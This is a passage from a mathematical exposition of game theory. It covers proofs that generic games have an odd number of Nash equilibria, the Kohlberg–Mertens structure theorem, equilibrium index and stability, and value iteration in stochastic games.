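where p is the profile of probabilities, uᵢ is the original expected payoff and the sum runs over player i's actions a. At t = 0 this is the original game. At t = 1 only the logarithms remain, and their sum is largest when all of a player's probabilities are equal. The game at t = 1 therefore has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone mixes evenly over all their actions.

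Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, players use every action whenever t is positive. The logarithms also make each player's payoff strictly concave in their own probabilities, so there is only one best reply, and setting derivatives to zero finds it. For any two actions a and b of player i, this gives

(1 − t)[uᵢ(a, p) − uᵢ(b, p)] + t/pᵢ(a) − t/pᵢ(b) = 0.

Multiplying by pᵢ(a)pᵢ(b) turns the condition into a polynomial equation. If t is counted as a variable, the system has one more unknown than independent equations, so its solutions typically form a curve.

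For the coordination game this curve can be calculated exactly. If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, the row player's condition is

(1 − t)(3q − 1) = t[1/(1 − p) − 1/p],

and the column player's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The right-hand side increases with p. If q were larger than p, the row player's condition would have the larger left-hand side but the smaller right-hand side, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out p > q, so p = q and

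t/(1 − t) = p(1 − p)(3p − 1)/(2p − 1).

The right-hand side is positive only if p is above 1/2 or below 1/3, so the curve has two arcs. One starts at p = 1/2 when t = 1. As t falls, p rises to 0.6 at t ≈ 0.49, 0.8 at t ≈ 0.27 and 0.9 at t ≈ 0.16, and the arc ends at (A,A) when t = 0. The other arc starts at (B,B) when t = 0, and t rises to about 0.096 before falling back to 0 at the mixed equilibrium, p = 1/3.

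In general, the arc that starts at t = 1 has to reach t = 0, because it cannot end anywhere else:

- It cannot stop at an interior point, since an arc of an algebraic curve always has a unique continuation, even where the curve crosses itself.
- It cannot reach a point with 0 < t < 1 where some probability is zero, because players use every action when t is positive.
- It cannot return to t = 1, because there is only one equilibrium there and only one arc starts from it.

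The end of the arc at t = 0 is a limit of equilibria, so by continuity it is an equilibrium of the original game. If every other equilibrium of that game is also the end of exactly one arc, the arcs join those other equilibria in pairs, so the total is odd.

At t = 0, the polynomial equations also have solutions that are not equilibria, including every non-equilibrium profile of pure strategies, such as (A,B) in the coordination game. These extra solutions do not affect the count, because no arc reaches them from positive values of t.

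A later method by Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson can find several equilibria on one path. It adds λ times a fixed set of bonuses to the payoffs and follows the equilibria as λ changes. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) explains that, along the path, λ starts at large positive values and eventually goes to minus infinity. The path therefore crosses λ = 0, where the game is the original one, an odd number of times.

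### Regular equilibria

Harsanyi's proof requires every equilibrium of the original game to be the end of exactly one arc. This is true of regular equilibria, which satisfy two conditions:

- Every unused action is strictly worse than the actions the player uses.
- The equations that make players indifferent between their used actions have an invertible derivative with respect to the probabilities.

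*Extreme Equilibria* (2026) includes both conditions in its definition of a regular equilibrium. Harsanyi used "regular" for the condition on the derivative and "quasi-strong" for the condition on unused actions.

If the derivative is invertible, the implicit function theorem shows that the equilibrium is isolated and moves smoothly when the payoffs change slightly. At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, the equations are 3q − 1 = 0 and 3p − 1 = 0. Their derivative has determinant −9, so it is invertible.

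The condition on unused actions ensures that the arc runs through valid probabilities. For small t, the probability of an unused action is approximately t divided by its shortfall, the amount by which its payoff is below the best payoff. This probability is positive if the shortfall is positive. In the game with two equilibria, the shortfall at (B,B) is zero and no arc reaches it, so the total is even.

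To show that almost every game has only regular equilibria, we fix the set of actions that each player uses. There are finitely many ways to do this, so it is enough to show that the exceptions have measure zero for each one. If an unused action is as good as the used ones, the payoffs and probabilities must satisfy one extra equation, which confines these games to a set of lower dimension.

For the condition on the derivative, Harsanyi used the fact that the indifference equations are linear in the payoffs. Each equation can be solved for a different payoff, so the probabilities and the remaining payoffs determine the whole game. The map from these probabilities and payoffs to the game is smooth, and it is between two spaces of the same dimension. Its derivative fails to be invertible exactly where the equilibrium violates the condition. By Sard's theorem, a smooth map's values at such points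 form a set of measure zero, even if there are many such points. For example, a constant function on the real line has zero derivative everywhere but takes only one value.

The exceptional games also form a closed set. Suppose a sequence of games converges, and each game has an equilibrium that is not regular. Some subsequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the limit game, and we can choose the subsequence so that the players always use the same actions and the same regularity condition fails. If the probability of one of these actions falls to zero in the limit, the action is unused there but still a best reply, so the limit equilibrium is not regular. If no probability falls to zero, the tie or the zero determinant persists by continuity, so the limit equilibrium is again not regular.

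Special families of games again need their own proofs. In a potential game, for example, a single function describes every player's incentive to deviate. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) proved in *Regular Potential Games* that almost every potential game is regular and therefore has a finite and odd number of equilibria.

Regular equilibria are also trembling-hand perfect. Suppose players must give every action a small minimum probability. Near a regular equilibrium, each unused action is strictly worse than the used ones, so players give it exactly its minimum probability. This changes the indifference equations only slightly, so by the implicit function theorem they still have a solution nearby. That solution is an equilibrium of the perturbed game, and it converges to the original equilibrium as the minimum probabilities go to zero. So in almost every game, all equilibria are perfect, and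 their number is odd.

Perfection excludes equilibria only in exceptional games, but some of these games are economically important. When players move in turn, several strategy profiles can lead to the same outcome, so their payoffs are equal. In the earlier game of market entry, the monopolist's plan does not affect the payoffs if the entrant stays out. The entrant can stay out in equilibrium whenever the monopolist would fight with probability at least 1/2. There are therefore infinitely many equilibria in which the entrant stays out, and none of them is perfect.

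### How large the number can be

Quint and Shubik based their conjecture, that a nondegenerate n × n game has at most 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, on the game in which both players receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For every non-empty set of actions, this game has an equilibrium in which both players mix evenly over that set, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. According to their abstract, which Fellman quotes in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), Quint and Shubik also showed that for every odd number from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1, some n × n game has exactly that many equilibria. *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012) recounts that in 2002 they proved the conjecture for games in which both players always receive the same payoff.

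The polytopes from the Lemke–Howson algorithm give an upper bound on the number of Nash equilibria in any nondegenerate two-player game. Each equilibrium uses a different corner of a player's polytope, and the artificial equilibrium uses one more, so there are fewer Nash equilibria than corners. The matching game's polytope is a cube with 2ⁿ corners, but other polytopes have more. For n = 6, the cube has 64 corners and the maximum is 112. Von Stengel labelled two copies of a 112-corner polytope so that 76 pairs of corners have all the labels. One of these pairs is the artificial equilibrium, and the other 75 are the Nash equilibria that refute the conjecture. For large n, his construction gives roughly 2.4ⁿ/√n equilibria, while the upper bound is roughly 2.6ⁿ/√n.

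The case n = 5 remained open until *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) proved that the maximum number of equilibria is 31, as conjectured. Counting corners gives only an upper bound of 41. The paper lowers this bound by using the index, which is +1 or −1 for each equilibrium. Two equilibria whose corners share an edge must have opposite signs, so at most two corners of a triangular face can belong to equilibria. Part of the proof is a computer check of 159,375 types of polytope.

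*Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) studies games in which the players have different numbers of actions. With two rows and n columns, the row player's polytope is a polygon with at most n + 2 corners. The number of equilibria, including the artificial one, is even, so if n is odd and the polygon has n + 2 corners, at least one corner corresponds to none of them.

With three rows, the polytope is a solid with at most 2n + 2 corners. All of them can belong to equilibria exactly when every face has an even number of sides. Such solids exist for n = 3 and every n ≥ 5, but not for n = 4. A 3 × 6 game can therefore have 13 equilibria.

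| Size of game | Upper bound from counting corners | Largest number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × n, n even | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| 2 × n, n odd | n + 1 | n |
| 3 × 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 × n, n = 3 or n ≥ 5 | 2n + 1 | 2n + 1 |
| 4 × 5 | 26 | 17 |
| 5 × 5 | 41 | 31 |
| 6 × 6 | 111 | at least 75 |

If the number of rows stays fixed while the number of columns grows, almost all corners belong to equilibria in some games, and the remaining proportion shrinks like 1/n. Ickstadt and colleagues caution that these games are unlikely to arise in practice because their payoffs must be specified very precisely.

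For more than two players the range is wider, because the equations are no longer linear. Vujić shows that if each player has two actions, the maximum number of equilibria is between 37 and 65 for four players and between 187 and 326 for five. For three players, the upper bound falls from 16 to 15 because the number must be odd. In *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, Turocy (2016) presents a three-player game with nine equilibria and states that nine is the maximum. Vujić suspects that his lower bounds are exact, but has not proved it.

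## The Kohlberg–Mertens theorem on the set of all games and equilibria

Path-following proofs start from one game and trace a curve that leads to its equilibria. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens instead considered all games of a given size together. If every game is paired with each of its equilibria, the resulting set of pairs is the equilibrium graph. The structure theorem in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) has two parts:

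- The equilibrium graph is homeomorphic to the space of games. This means that there is a one-to-one correspondence between them that is continuous in both directions.
- The projection, which sends each pair to its game and drops the equilibrium, can be continuously deformed into this correspondence.

Kohlberg and Mertens gave a topological reason for the oddness theorem, which was by then more than a decade old. The same reasoning also covers the exceptional games.

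The theorem is easiest to picture with one player and two actions, A and B. Let d be the payoff from A minus the payoff from B, and let p be the probability of A. The best choice is p = 0 if d is negative and p = 1 if d is positive, and every p is equally good if d = 0. The graph of equilibria, with p plotted against d, therefore consists of two horizontal half-lines joined by a vertical segment. The number w = d + 2p − 1 increases continuously from −∞ to ∞ along this graph, so it identifies the graph with the real line. The projection from w to d sends the whole vertical segment to 0, but it moves no number by more than 1. Sliding each d back to the w it came from deforms the projection into the identity map.

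With more players, the graph can fold back over the space of games, so that several equilibria lie above the same game.

### Coding an equilibrium

The proof of the first part starts by splitting each player's payoffs. Let a be an action of player i and b a combination of the other players' actions. Define gᵢ(a) as the plain average of uᵢ(a, b) over all combinations b, and the remainder as

rᵢ(a, b) = uᵢ(a, b) − gᵢ(a).

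For each action a, the remainders average to zero over the opponents' actions. In the coordination game, action A gives the row player 2 or 0 and action B gives 0 or 1, so the averages are 1 and 1/2. The remainders are 1 and −1 for A, and −1/2 and 1/2 for B. Changing an action's average while keeping the remainders adds the same amount to the player's payoff from that action, whatever the others do.

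Now take an equilibrium σ of the game and give each action the code

zᵢ(a) = σᵢ(a) + uᵢ(a, σ),

which is the probability of the action plus its expected payoff. The correspondence sends the pair (game, σ) to the game that has the same remainders but has the codes z in place of the averages g. There are as many codes as averages, so the result is a game of the same size.

It may seem that adding a probability to a payoff loses information, since a code of 1 could be 1/3 + 2/3 or 0 + 1. The equilibrium condition makes it possible to separate them. Let v be player i's equilibrium payoff. An action that the player uses earns exactly v, so its code exceeds v by its probability. An unused action earns at most v, so its code is at most v. The positive parts of zᵢ(a) − v are therefore the probabilities, and

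Σ max(0, zᵢ(a) − v) = 1.

As v rises, the left-hand side falls continuously from arbitrarily large values to zero, strictly as long as it is positive, so exactly one v solves the equation. Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, compare the codes to poles standing in water. When the water has risen until the lengths above the surface add up to 1, the water level is the payoff, and the length of each pole above the surface is the probability of the corresponding action.

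At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 from either action. The codes are z(A) = 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 and z(B) = 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. We can recover the probabilities from the codes alone. The equation holds at v = 2/3, because (1 − 2/3) + (4/3 − 2/3) = 1, and the two terms are the probabilities of A and B.

The averages come back in the same way. Since the expected payoff of an action is its average plus its expected remainder,

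gᵢ(a) = zᵢ(a) − σᵢ(a) − rᵢ(a, σ).

For A in the coordination game, the expected remainder is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the average is 1 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, as it should be.

We still have to check that every list of remainders and codes comes from some equilibrium. Given any codes, we find v for each player, take the positive parts as probabilities, and define the averages by the last formula. In the resulting game, action a earns zᵢ(a) − σᵢ(a). This equals v for every action with positive probability and is at most v for the others, so σ is an equilibrium. Since v depends continuously on the codes, both directions of the correspondence are continuous, which proves the first part. Pahl (2023) writes out both maps for any number of players in *Polytope-Form Games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-Form Games*.

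The codes are also useful for computation. Adsul and colleagues point out that several algorithms, including Govindan and Robert Wilson's continuation method, amount to following a path on the equilibrium graph with the codes as coordinates.

### Why the degree is one

In these coordinates, the projection becomes a map f from the space of games to itself. It keeps the remainders and replaces the codes z by the averages g. To deform it, subtract only a fraction t of what the formula for g subtracts:

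fₜ: zᵢ(a) → zᵢ(a) − t · [σᵢ(a) + rᵢ(a, σ)].

At t = 1 this is the projection, and at t = 0 it is the identity.

A deformation of this kind is informative only if solutions cannot escape to infinity. They cannot do so here, because the quantity in brackets is at most 1 plus the largest remainder in absolute value, and the remainders do not change. So for any bounded set of games, the codes that fₜ sends into it, for all t between 0 and 1, together lie in a bounded set. Pahl expresses this by adding a point at infinity, which turns the space of games into a sphere, and noting that the deformation extends to the whole sphere.

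The degree of such a map is the number of points it sends to a typical target, with each point counted as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the determinant of the map's derivative there. During a deformation, these points can appear or vanish only in pairs with opposite signs, so the total does not change. The identity sends exactly one point to each target, with a positive determinant, so its degree is one, and therefore the degree of f is also one.

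The points that f maps to a game encode its equilibria. Each point counts as +1 or −1, and these signs sum to 1. If m points count as −1, then m + 1 count as +1, so the game has 2m + 1 equilibria, an odd number.

This argument applies only to typical games, so it remains to show that the exceptions have measure zero. As long as the set of actions in use does not change, f is a polynomial map, and Sard's theorem applies as it did in Harsanyi's proof. The formula for f changes only where the code of some action equals v, that is, where an unused action is as good as the used ones. Such codes form a set of lower dimension, and f stretches distances by a bounded factor on any bounded region, so the corresponding games also have measure zero. For every other game, the codes form a closed and bounded set of isolated points, so there are finitely many.

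It also follows that every game has an equilibrium. If some game had none, it would not be in the image of f. Nearby games would have no equilibria either, because the codes for a bounded set of games are bounded and a limit of equilibria is an equilibrium. The signed count for these games would then be 0, but it must be 1.

The signs, too, partly predate 1986. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, credit Shapley's 1974 paper with assigning +1 or −1 to each equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game and proving that the sum is +1. In Shapley's version, the two ends of every Lemke–Howson path have opposite signs and the artificial equilibrium has sign −1. The structure theorem gives a single explanation of the signs for any number of players.

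### Families of games

The proof depends on changing each player's averages freely. In a zero-sum game, a bonus for one player is a loss for the other, so the coded game is usually not zero-sum. The theorem therefore does not describe the equilibrium graph restricted to zero-sum games.

For two players, Adsul and colleagues repaired this with a different correspondence, which leaves the sum of the two players' payoffs in each cell unchanged. When it adds a bonus to the row player's payoffs in a row, it subtracts the same amount from the column player's payoffs in that row. The column player cannot change the amount subtracted by switching columns, so the column player's best replies stay the same.

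Ties between payoffs in a game tree cause further problems. According to *Structure theorems for game trees*, a counterexample rules out an analogous theorem for the graph of equilibrium outcomes over the payoffs at the ends of the tree, but an analogue holds if small perturbations of the strategies give every path through the tree positive probability.

### The index in two examples

The index of a regular equilibrium is the sign it contributes to the count. If the equilibrium is strict, meaning that every player would lose by switching to any other action, a small change in the codes leaves the probabilities at 0 and 1. The averages then move exactly as the codes do, so the derivative is the identity and the index is +1.

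In almost every game, all pure equilibria are strict and so have index +1. Because the indices of all equilibria sum to +1, such a game with k ≥ 1 pure equilibria must also have at least k − 1 mixed equilibria of index −1. Faruk Gül, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published this bound in 1993.

In the coordination game, (A,A) and (B,B) are strict, so the mixed equilibrium must have index −1. A direct calculation confirms this. Only differences between the two actions matter, so let h₁ and h₂ be the players' averages for A minus their averages for B, and let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding differences between codes. If the column player chooses A with probability q, the row player's advantage from A is h₁ + 3q − 3/2. When both players mix, this advantage is zero and w₂ = 2q − 1, which gives

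h₁ = −(3/2)w₂ and, by the same reasoning, h₂ = −(3/2)w₁.

The derivative of this map has determinant −9/4, so the index is −1. The sums of each player's two codes contribute a factor of 1.

| Equilibrium | Code of A | Code of B | Payoff v | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 3 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Mixed | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| (B,B) | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

These formulas also describe the game when the players receive bonuses for A or B. The game has three equilibria if (h₁, h₂) lies inside the square where both coordinates are between −3/2 and 3/2. It has only one if (h₁, h₂) lies outside the square and neither coordinate is 3/2 or −3/2. The coordination game itself has h₁ = h₂ = 1/2.

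Adding 1 to each player's payoff for choosing A moves the game to a corner of the square. The advantage of A is now 3q for the row player, and symmetrically for the column player, so the best replies are the same as in the earlier game with two equilibria, (A,A) and (B,B). Again, a small payoff change can either remove (B,B) or split it into a strict equilibrium and a mixed one, whose indices add up to 0. So (B,B) has index 0, (A,A) has index +1, and the sum is still +1.

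If only the row player receives the extra 1, the game lies on an edge. One equilibrium is (A,A). In the others, the column player chooses B and the row player, who is indifferent, chooses A with any probability from 0 to 1/3. These other equilibria form a connected component, which is a connected set of equilibria that no larger connected set of equilibria contains. This component has index 0. The index of a component is the sum of the indices of the equilibria near it in a nearby generic game, and Pahl proves that this sum is the same for all generic games close enough to the original.

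### Index and degree

"Index" originally had a different meaning, from fixed-point theory. Suppose F is a smooth map from strategy profiles to strategy profiles whose fixed points are the equilibria of a game. The fixed-point index of an equilibrium is the sign of the determinant of the derivative of σ − F(σ). This index depends on how the map behaves within one game, whereas the degree depends on how equilibria move from game to game. One might also expect different choices of F to give different signs.

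Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map F shows the connection. It adds each action's expected payoff to its probability, as the code does. The action's new probability is the amount by which this sum exceeds the water level, or zero if it does not. Near the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, F changes p to p + (3q − 1)/2 and q to q + (3p − 1)/2. The derivative of σ − F(σ) again has determinant −9/4.

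Govindan and Wilson (1997) proved in *Equivalence and Invariance of the Index and Degree of Nash Equilibria* that the index from this map equals the degree. For two-player games, Wilson and Govindan (1997) showed in *Uniqueness of the index for Nash equilibria of two-player games* that every map whose roots are the equilibria gives the same index, which agrees with Shapley's. In 2000 Demichelis and Germano gave a more direct proof of the equality for all finite games. Their result covers every map that depends continuously on both payoffs and strategies and has the equilibria as its fixed points, including the map T from Nash's 1951 proof.

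One consequence is that some equilibria are unstable under essentially any process by which players adjust their strategies over time, because these processes assign the same indices. As Kontogiannis and colleagues summarise, an isolated equilibrium can attract all nearby play under such a process only if its index is +1.

### Components that survive small changes

The oddness theorem does not cover the exceptional games, but the degree argument still applies to them. The equilibria of a finite game satisfy finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, so they form finitely many connected components. The indices of these components add up to +1, so at least one component has a positive index.

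A component with a non-zero index survives every sufficiently small change in the payoffs. We can surround its codes with a small region whose closure contains no codes of other equilibria. If the change is small enough, no equilibrium of the new game has its code on the region's boundary. Otherwise, a limit of such equilibria as the change shrinks to zero would be an equilibrium of the original game with its code on the boundary. The signed count inside the region therefore stays the same and is not zero, so the new game has an equilibrium near the component.

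The market-entry game from the earlier discussion of perfect equilibria shows that a component with index 0 can disappear when payoffs change slightly. The game has a strict equilibrium with index +1, in which the entrant enters and the monopolist yields, so the component in which the entrant stays out must have index 0. If the monopolist receives slightly more for planning to yield when the entrant stays out, yielding is always better than fighting, and the entire component disappears.

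Surviving sets may have to contain more than one equilibrium. Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023), in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*, discuss this example from Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **m** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, −1 |

The equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Its corners, in order, are (t,L), (t,R), (m,R), (m,M), (b,M) and (b,L). Along each side, one player keeps the same action and the other shifts gradually between two equally good ones. Since the loop is the only component of equilibria, its index is +1, and every game with slightly different payoffs has an equilibrium near it.

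No single point of the loop survives every small change in the payoffs. If we add a small ε > 0 to the row player's payoff from t and to the column player's payoff from L, then t is strictly better than the other rows against every column, and L is the best reply to t, so (t,L) is the only equilibrium. If we instead add ε to the row player's payoff from b, and add ε to the column player's payoff from M and ε/2 to the payoff from L, then L strictly dominates R, b is the best row against both remaining columns, and M is the best reply to b, so (b,M) is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium that survived both changes would have to be close to both (t,L) and (b,M), which are different corners of the loop.

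### Stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens asked which equilibria are self-enforcing, and their answer was a set of equilibria instead of a single one. They required a solution to respect backward induction, which is reasoning from the last decision to the first, and not to depend on strategies that iterated dominance eliminates. They also required invariance, meaning that adding an action that duplicates a mixture of existing actions does not change the solution.

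Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets are minimal closed sets of equilibria such that, if players make mistakes with small enough probabilities, the resulting game has an equilibrium near the set, whatever the pattern of mistakes. Trembling-hand perfection requires a nearby equilibrium for only one pattern. In the game with two equilibria, the stable set contains only (A,A).

The structure theorem implies that stable sets exist. If players occasionally play an unintended action by mistake, the expected payoffs from their intended actions differ only slightly from the original payoffs, so the mistakes amount to a small payoff change. After any such change, the game still has an equilibrium near each component with non-zero index. By compactness, such a component contains a minimal closed subset with the same property. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that stable sets are single points in generic games,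 although they can be large in exceptional ones.

Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, later redefined stable sets to meet all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. Mertens strengthened the definition in another direction. He required that each perturbed game have an equilibrium near the set, and also that no deformation of the projection near the set that respects the boundary can make the projection miss part of the space of perturbed games. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) describes this topological robustness as much stronger than the usual kind and derives it from axioms stated without reference to perturbations.

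The two kinds of robustness differ. Esther Hauk and Sjaak Hurkens found in 2002 that a component with index 0 can survive all small payoff changes. This can happen if every nearby generic game has equilibria of both signs close to the component, and the signs cancel.

Duplicate actions close this gap. They leave the strategic situation unchanged but allow more ways of changing the payoffs, since two copies of an action can receive different bonuses. Govindan and Wilson proved that a component has index 0 exactly when, for every ε > 0, one can add duplicate actions and then change the payoffs by less than ε so that no equilibrium remains near the component. *Essential Equilibria* (Wilson and Govindan, 2005) states the result as an equivalence between the essential components, those with a non-zero index, and the connected sets that are "uniformly hyperstable". "Uniformly" means that the same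 bound on the size of the payoff changes works for all versions of the game.

The case where the bound may differ for each version is harder. Govindan and Wilson, and later Hauk and Hurkens, conjectured that the surviving components are still exactly those with a non-zero index. Pahl and Pimienta (2024) proved this for two-player game trees with generic payoffs in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*.

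### O'Neill's theorem for games

The index of a component also limits which equilibria a small change can produce nearby. For fixed points in general, Barrett O'Neill showed in 1953 that the index is the only limit. Suppose that, in two or more dimensions, finitely many points in a component are assigned integers that add up to its index. Then some map, as close as desired to the original, has exactly those points as its fixed points near the component, with those integers as their indices.

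O'Neill's theorem does not apply directly to payoff changes, because most maps do not come from games. Govindan and colleagues proved a version for payoff changes. It allows duplicate actions, and each chosen point receives index +1 or −1.

Their example uses the six-sided loop and the point halfway between (t,L) and (b,L). The column player is first given a duplicate of L, called L′. Small changes to the payoffs can then make m, M and R strictly dominated, which leaves two actions for each player. If the row player receives a small bonus at (t,L) and (b,L′) and the column player receives one at (t,L′) and (b,L), their interests conflict as in matching pennies. The only equilibrium is an even mixture by both players, and its index is +1. If both players instead receive the bonus at (t,L) and (b,L′), the result is a coordination game with three equilibria, and the even mixture has index −1.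 Since L′ is a copy of L, the even mixture corresponds to the halfway point in both cases. The index of that point therefore depends on how the payoffs are changed, and only the total index of the loop is fixed.

If a component has a positive index, every small enough generic change to the game produces at least one equilibrium of index +1 near it, whereas if the index is negative, some such changes produce only equilibria of index −1 there.

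Govindan and colleagues' theorem left open whether isolated equilibria in the interior of the strategy space, where every action has positive probability, could have indices other than +1 and −1. In two-player games, the index of such an equilibrium is always +1 or −1. Pahl (2026) proved in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria* that with three players the index can be any integer.

One of Pahl's examples, which Eilon Solan and O. N. Solan devised, has three players with two actions each and an equilibrium in which everyone mixes evenly. Let z, x and y be the amounts by which players 1, 2 and 3 raise the probability of their first action above 1/2. The indifference conditions are

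x − y + xy = 0, y − z + yz = 0 and z − x + zx = 0.

The derivative at zero is not invertible, so its determinant cannot be used to find the index. But solving the first two equations for x and z turns the left-hand side of the third into 3y²/(1 − y²), which is never negative near y = 0. If player 3 receives a small bonus for the first action, the third equation has no solution nearby, so the equilibrium disappears. So its index is 0, even though it is isolated and every player uses every action.

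### Sustainable equilibria

In a generic game, every equilibrium has index +1 or −1, so all of them survive small payoff changes. This kind of robustness therefore cannot rule out the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game. Roger Myerson proposed a different test. He argued that people play most games in a society where others have played them before, and that an equilibrium can become a cultural norm. On this view, choosing A and choosing B could both be norms, but the mixed equilibrium could not. Myerson conjectured that the index distinguishes the equilibria that can become norms from the rest.

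Josef Hofbauer turned the idea into a definition, which Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020), in *On Sustainable Equilibria*, adopt. An equilibrium is sustainable if it can be made the only equilibrium by adding or removing actions that are strictly worse than the equilibrium actions when everyone else follows the equilibrium. The following table uses their method to make (A,A) unique in the coordination game by adding an action C:

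| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **C** | 1, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

At (A,A), switching to C lowers a player's payoff from 2 to 1. C is better than B against every action, so neither player uses B in equilibrium. Without B, A is always better than C, so (A,A) is the only equilibrium.

No such addition can make the mixed equilibrium unique. The mixed equilibrium has index −1, and adding or removing inferior actions does not change an equilibrium's index, but a game's only equilibrium must have index +1. Govindan and colleagues proved conversely that, in any finite game, every isolated equilibrium with index +1 can be made unique by adding finitely many inferior actions. Arndt von Schemde and Bernhard von Stengel had already proved this for nondegenerate two-player games.

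The index sometimes conflicts with Myerson's intuition. In the earlier game that rewards both players equally for choosing the same action, with three actions each, the three pure equilibria have index +1 and the three equilibria that mix two actions have index −1. The equilibrium in which both players mix evenly over all three actions must then have index +1, so it is sustainable. Yet Hofbauer observed that every natural adjustment process moves away from it, because such processes increase the players' common payoff. It is an open question whether every game with only regular equilibria has an equilibrium that attracts nearby play under some natural process.

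Requiring a particular sign may also make equilibria harder to find. In a nondegenerate two-player game, the Lemke–Howson path from the artificial equilibrium always ends at an equilibrium of index +1, but the path can be exponentially long. Finding any equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for PPAD, a class of problems of finding another end of a path in a huge directed graph, given one end. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is complete for PPADS, in which the answer must be an end that a path leads into. Every problem in PPAD reduces to one in PPADS, but no reduction in the other direction is known.

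## Fixed-point proofs for stochastic games and the limits of dynamic programming

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players must play an equilibrium of the auxiliary game at every state, but the payoffs of these games include values that depend on the players' behavior. Value iteration, a standard method of dynamic programming, deals with this circularity by guessing the values, solving the auxiliary games, replacing the guess with the resulting payoffs and repeating. If the values always converged, the limit would give an equilibrium, and existence would follow from Nash's theorem for one-shot games.

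Value iteration converges if there is only one player or two players with opposed interests. With general payoffs it can cycle forever, so proving that an equilibrium exists requires another argument.

### One player, or two with opposed interests

Let V be a list with one value for each state. For a single player, a round of value iteration replaces V with FV, where

(FV)(s) = max over actions a of [u(s, a) + δ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)].

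Write ‖V − W‖ for the largest difference between two such lists in any state. As in the proof of the one-shot deviation principle, F multiplies this distance by at most δ, because V enters the payoffs only after multiplication by δ:

‖FV − FW‖ ≤ δ‖V − W‖.

A map is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two points to at most δ times its original size, for some fixed δ below 1. It has at most one fixed point, because the distance between two different fixed points would have to be at most δ times itself. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists and that applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. With δ = 0.9, the error falls by a factor of at least 10 every 22 applications.

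Shapley proved in 1953 that two-player zero-sum stochastic games also have a unique value in each state. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum one-shot game has a value, the average payoff that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can stop the row player from exceeding. Shapley's operator replaces V(s) with the value of the auxiliary game at s.

This operator satisfies the same inequality as F. Suppose that no payoff in a one-shot game changes by more than e. By keeping their old optimal strategies, the row player still guarantees at least the old value minus e, and the column player still concedes at most the old value plus e. The value therefore changes by at most e. Replacing V with W changes each payoff by at most δ‖V − W‖, so it changes the value by at most that amount.

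Sorin (2003), in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, shows that the fixed point V is the value of the whole stochastic game by adding up one inequality per period. If the row player uses an optimal strategy of the auxiliary game in every state, then the expected current payoff plus δ times the expected value of the next state is at least the value of the current state, whatever the column player does. Multiplying the inequality for period t by δᵗ and adding over all periods shows that the row player's total is at least V(s). By the same argument, the column player can hold that total to at most V(s). Both players therefore have stationary optimal strategies. A player who comes within ε of the optimum in each auxiliary game comes within ε/(1 − δ) of the optimum in the whole game.

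For example, suppose the column player pays the row player 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and nothing otherwise. The game ends after (A,A) and continues after any other outcome, and δ = 1/2. If continuing is worth v to the row player, the auxiliary payoffs are 1 at (A,A), 1 + v/2 at (B,B) and v/2 at a mismatch. Both players mix, and the value of the auxiliary game is

(1 + v/2 − v²/4) / (2 − v/2).

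Starting from v = 0, value iteration gives 0.5, 0.679, 0.737, 0.756 and 0.761. The limit is 3 − √5, about 0.764, where each player chooses A with probability 0.618. Each round reduces the error to roughly a third of its previous size, while the contraction inequality guarantees only a reduction to half.

Faster methods can lose this guarantee of convergence, even in zero-sum games. Policy iteration calculates the exact value of the current strategies before solving the auxiliary games again. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) shows that one fast version of policy iteration can fail to converge, despite the original proof that it would, and proposes a corrected version that always converges.

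### What goes wrong with general payoffs

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoffs, and small changes to the game change those payoffs only slightly, but neither is true of games in general.

The earlier coordination game ends after (A,A) and has δ = 1/2. If continuing is worth V to each player, the auxiliary payoffs are 2 at (A,A), 1 + V/2 at (B,B) and V/2 at a mismatch. At V = 0 the auxiliary game has three equilibria, worth 2, 1 and 2/3 to each player, so value iteration needs a rule for choosing among them.

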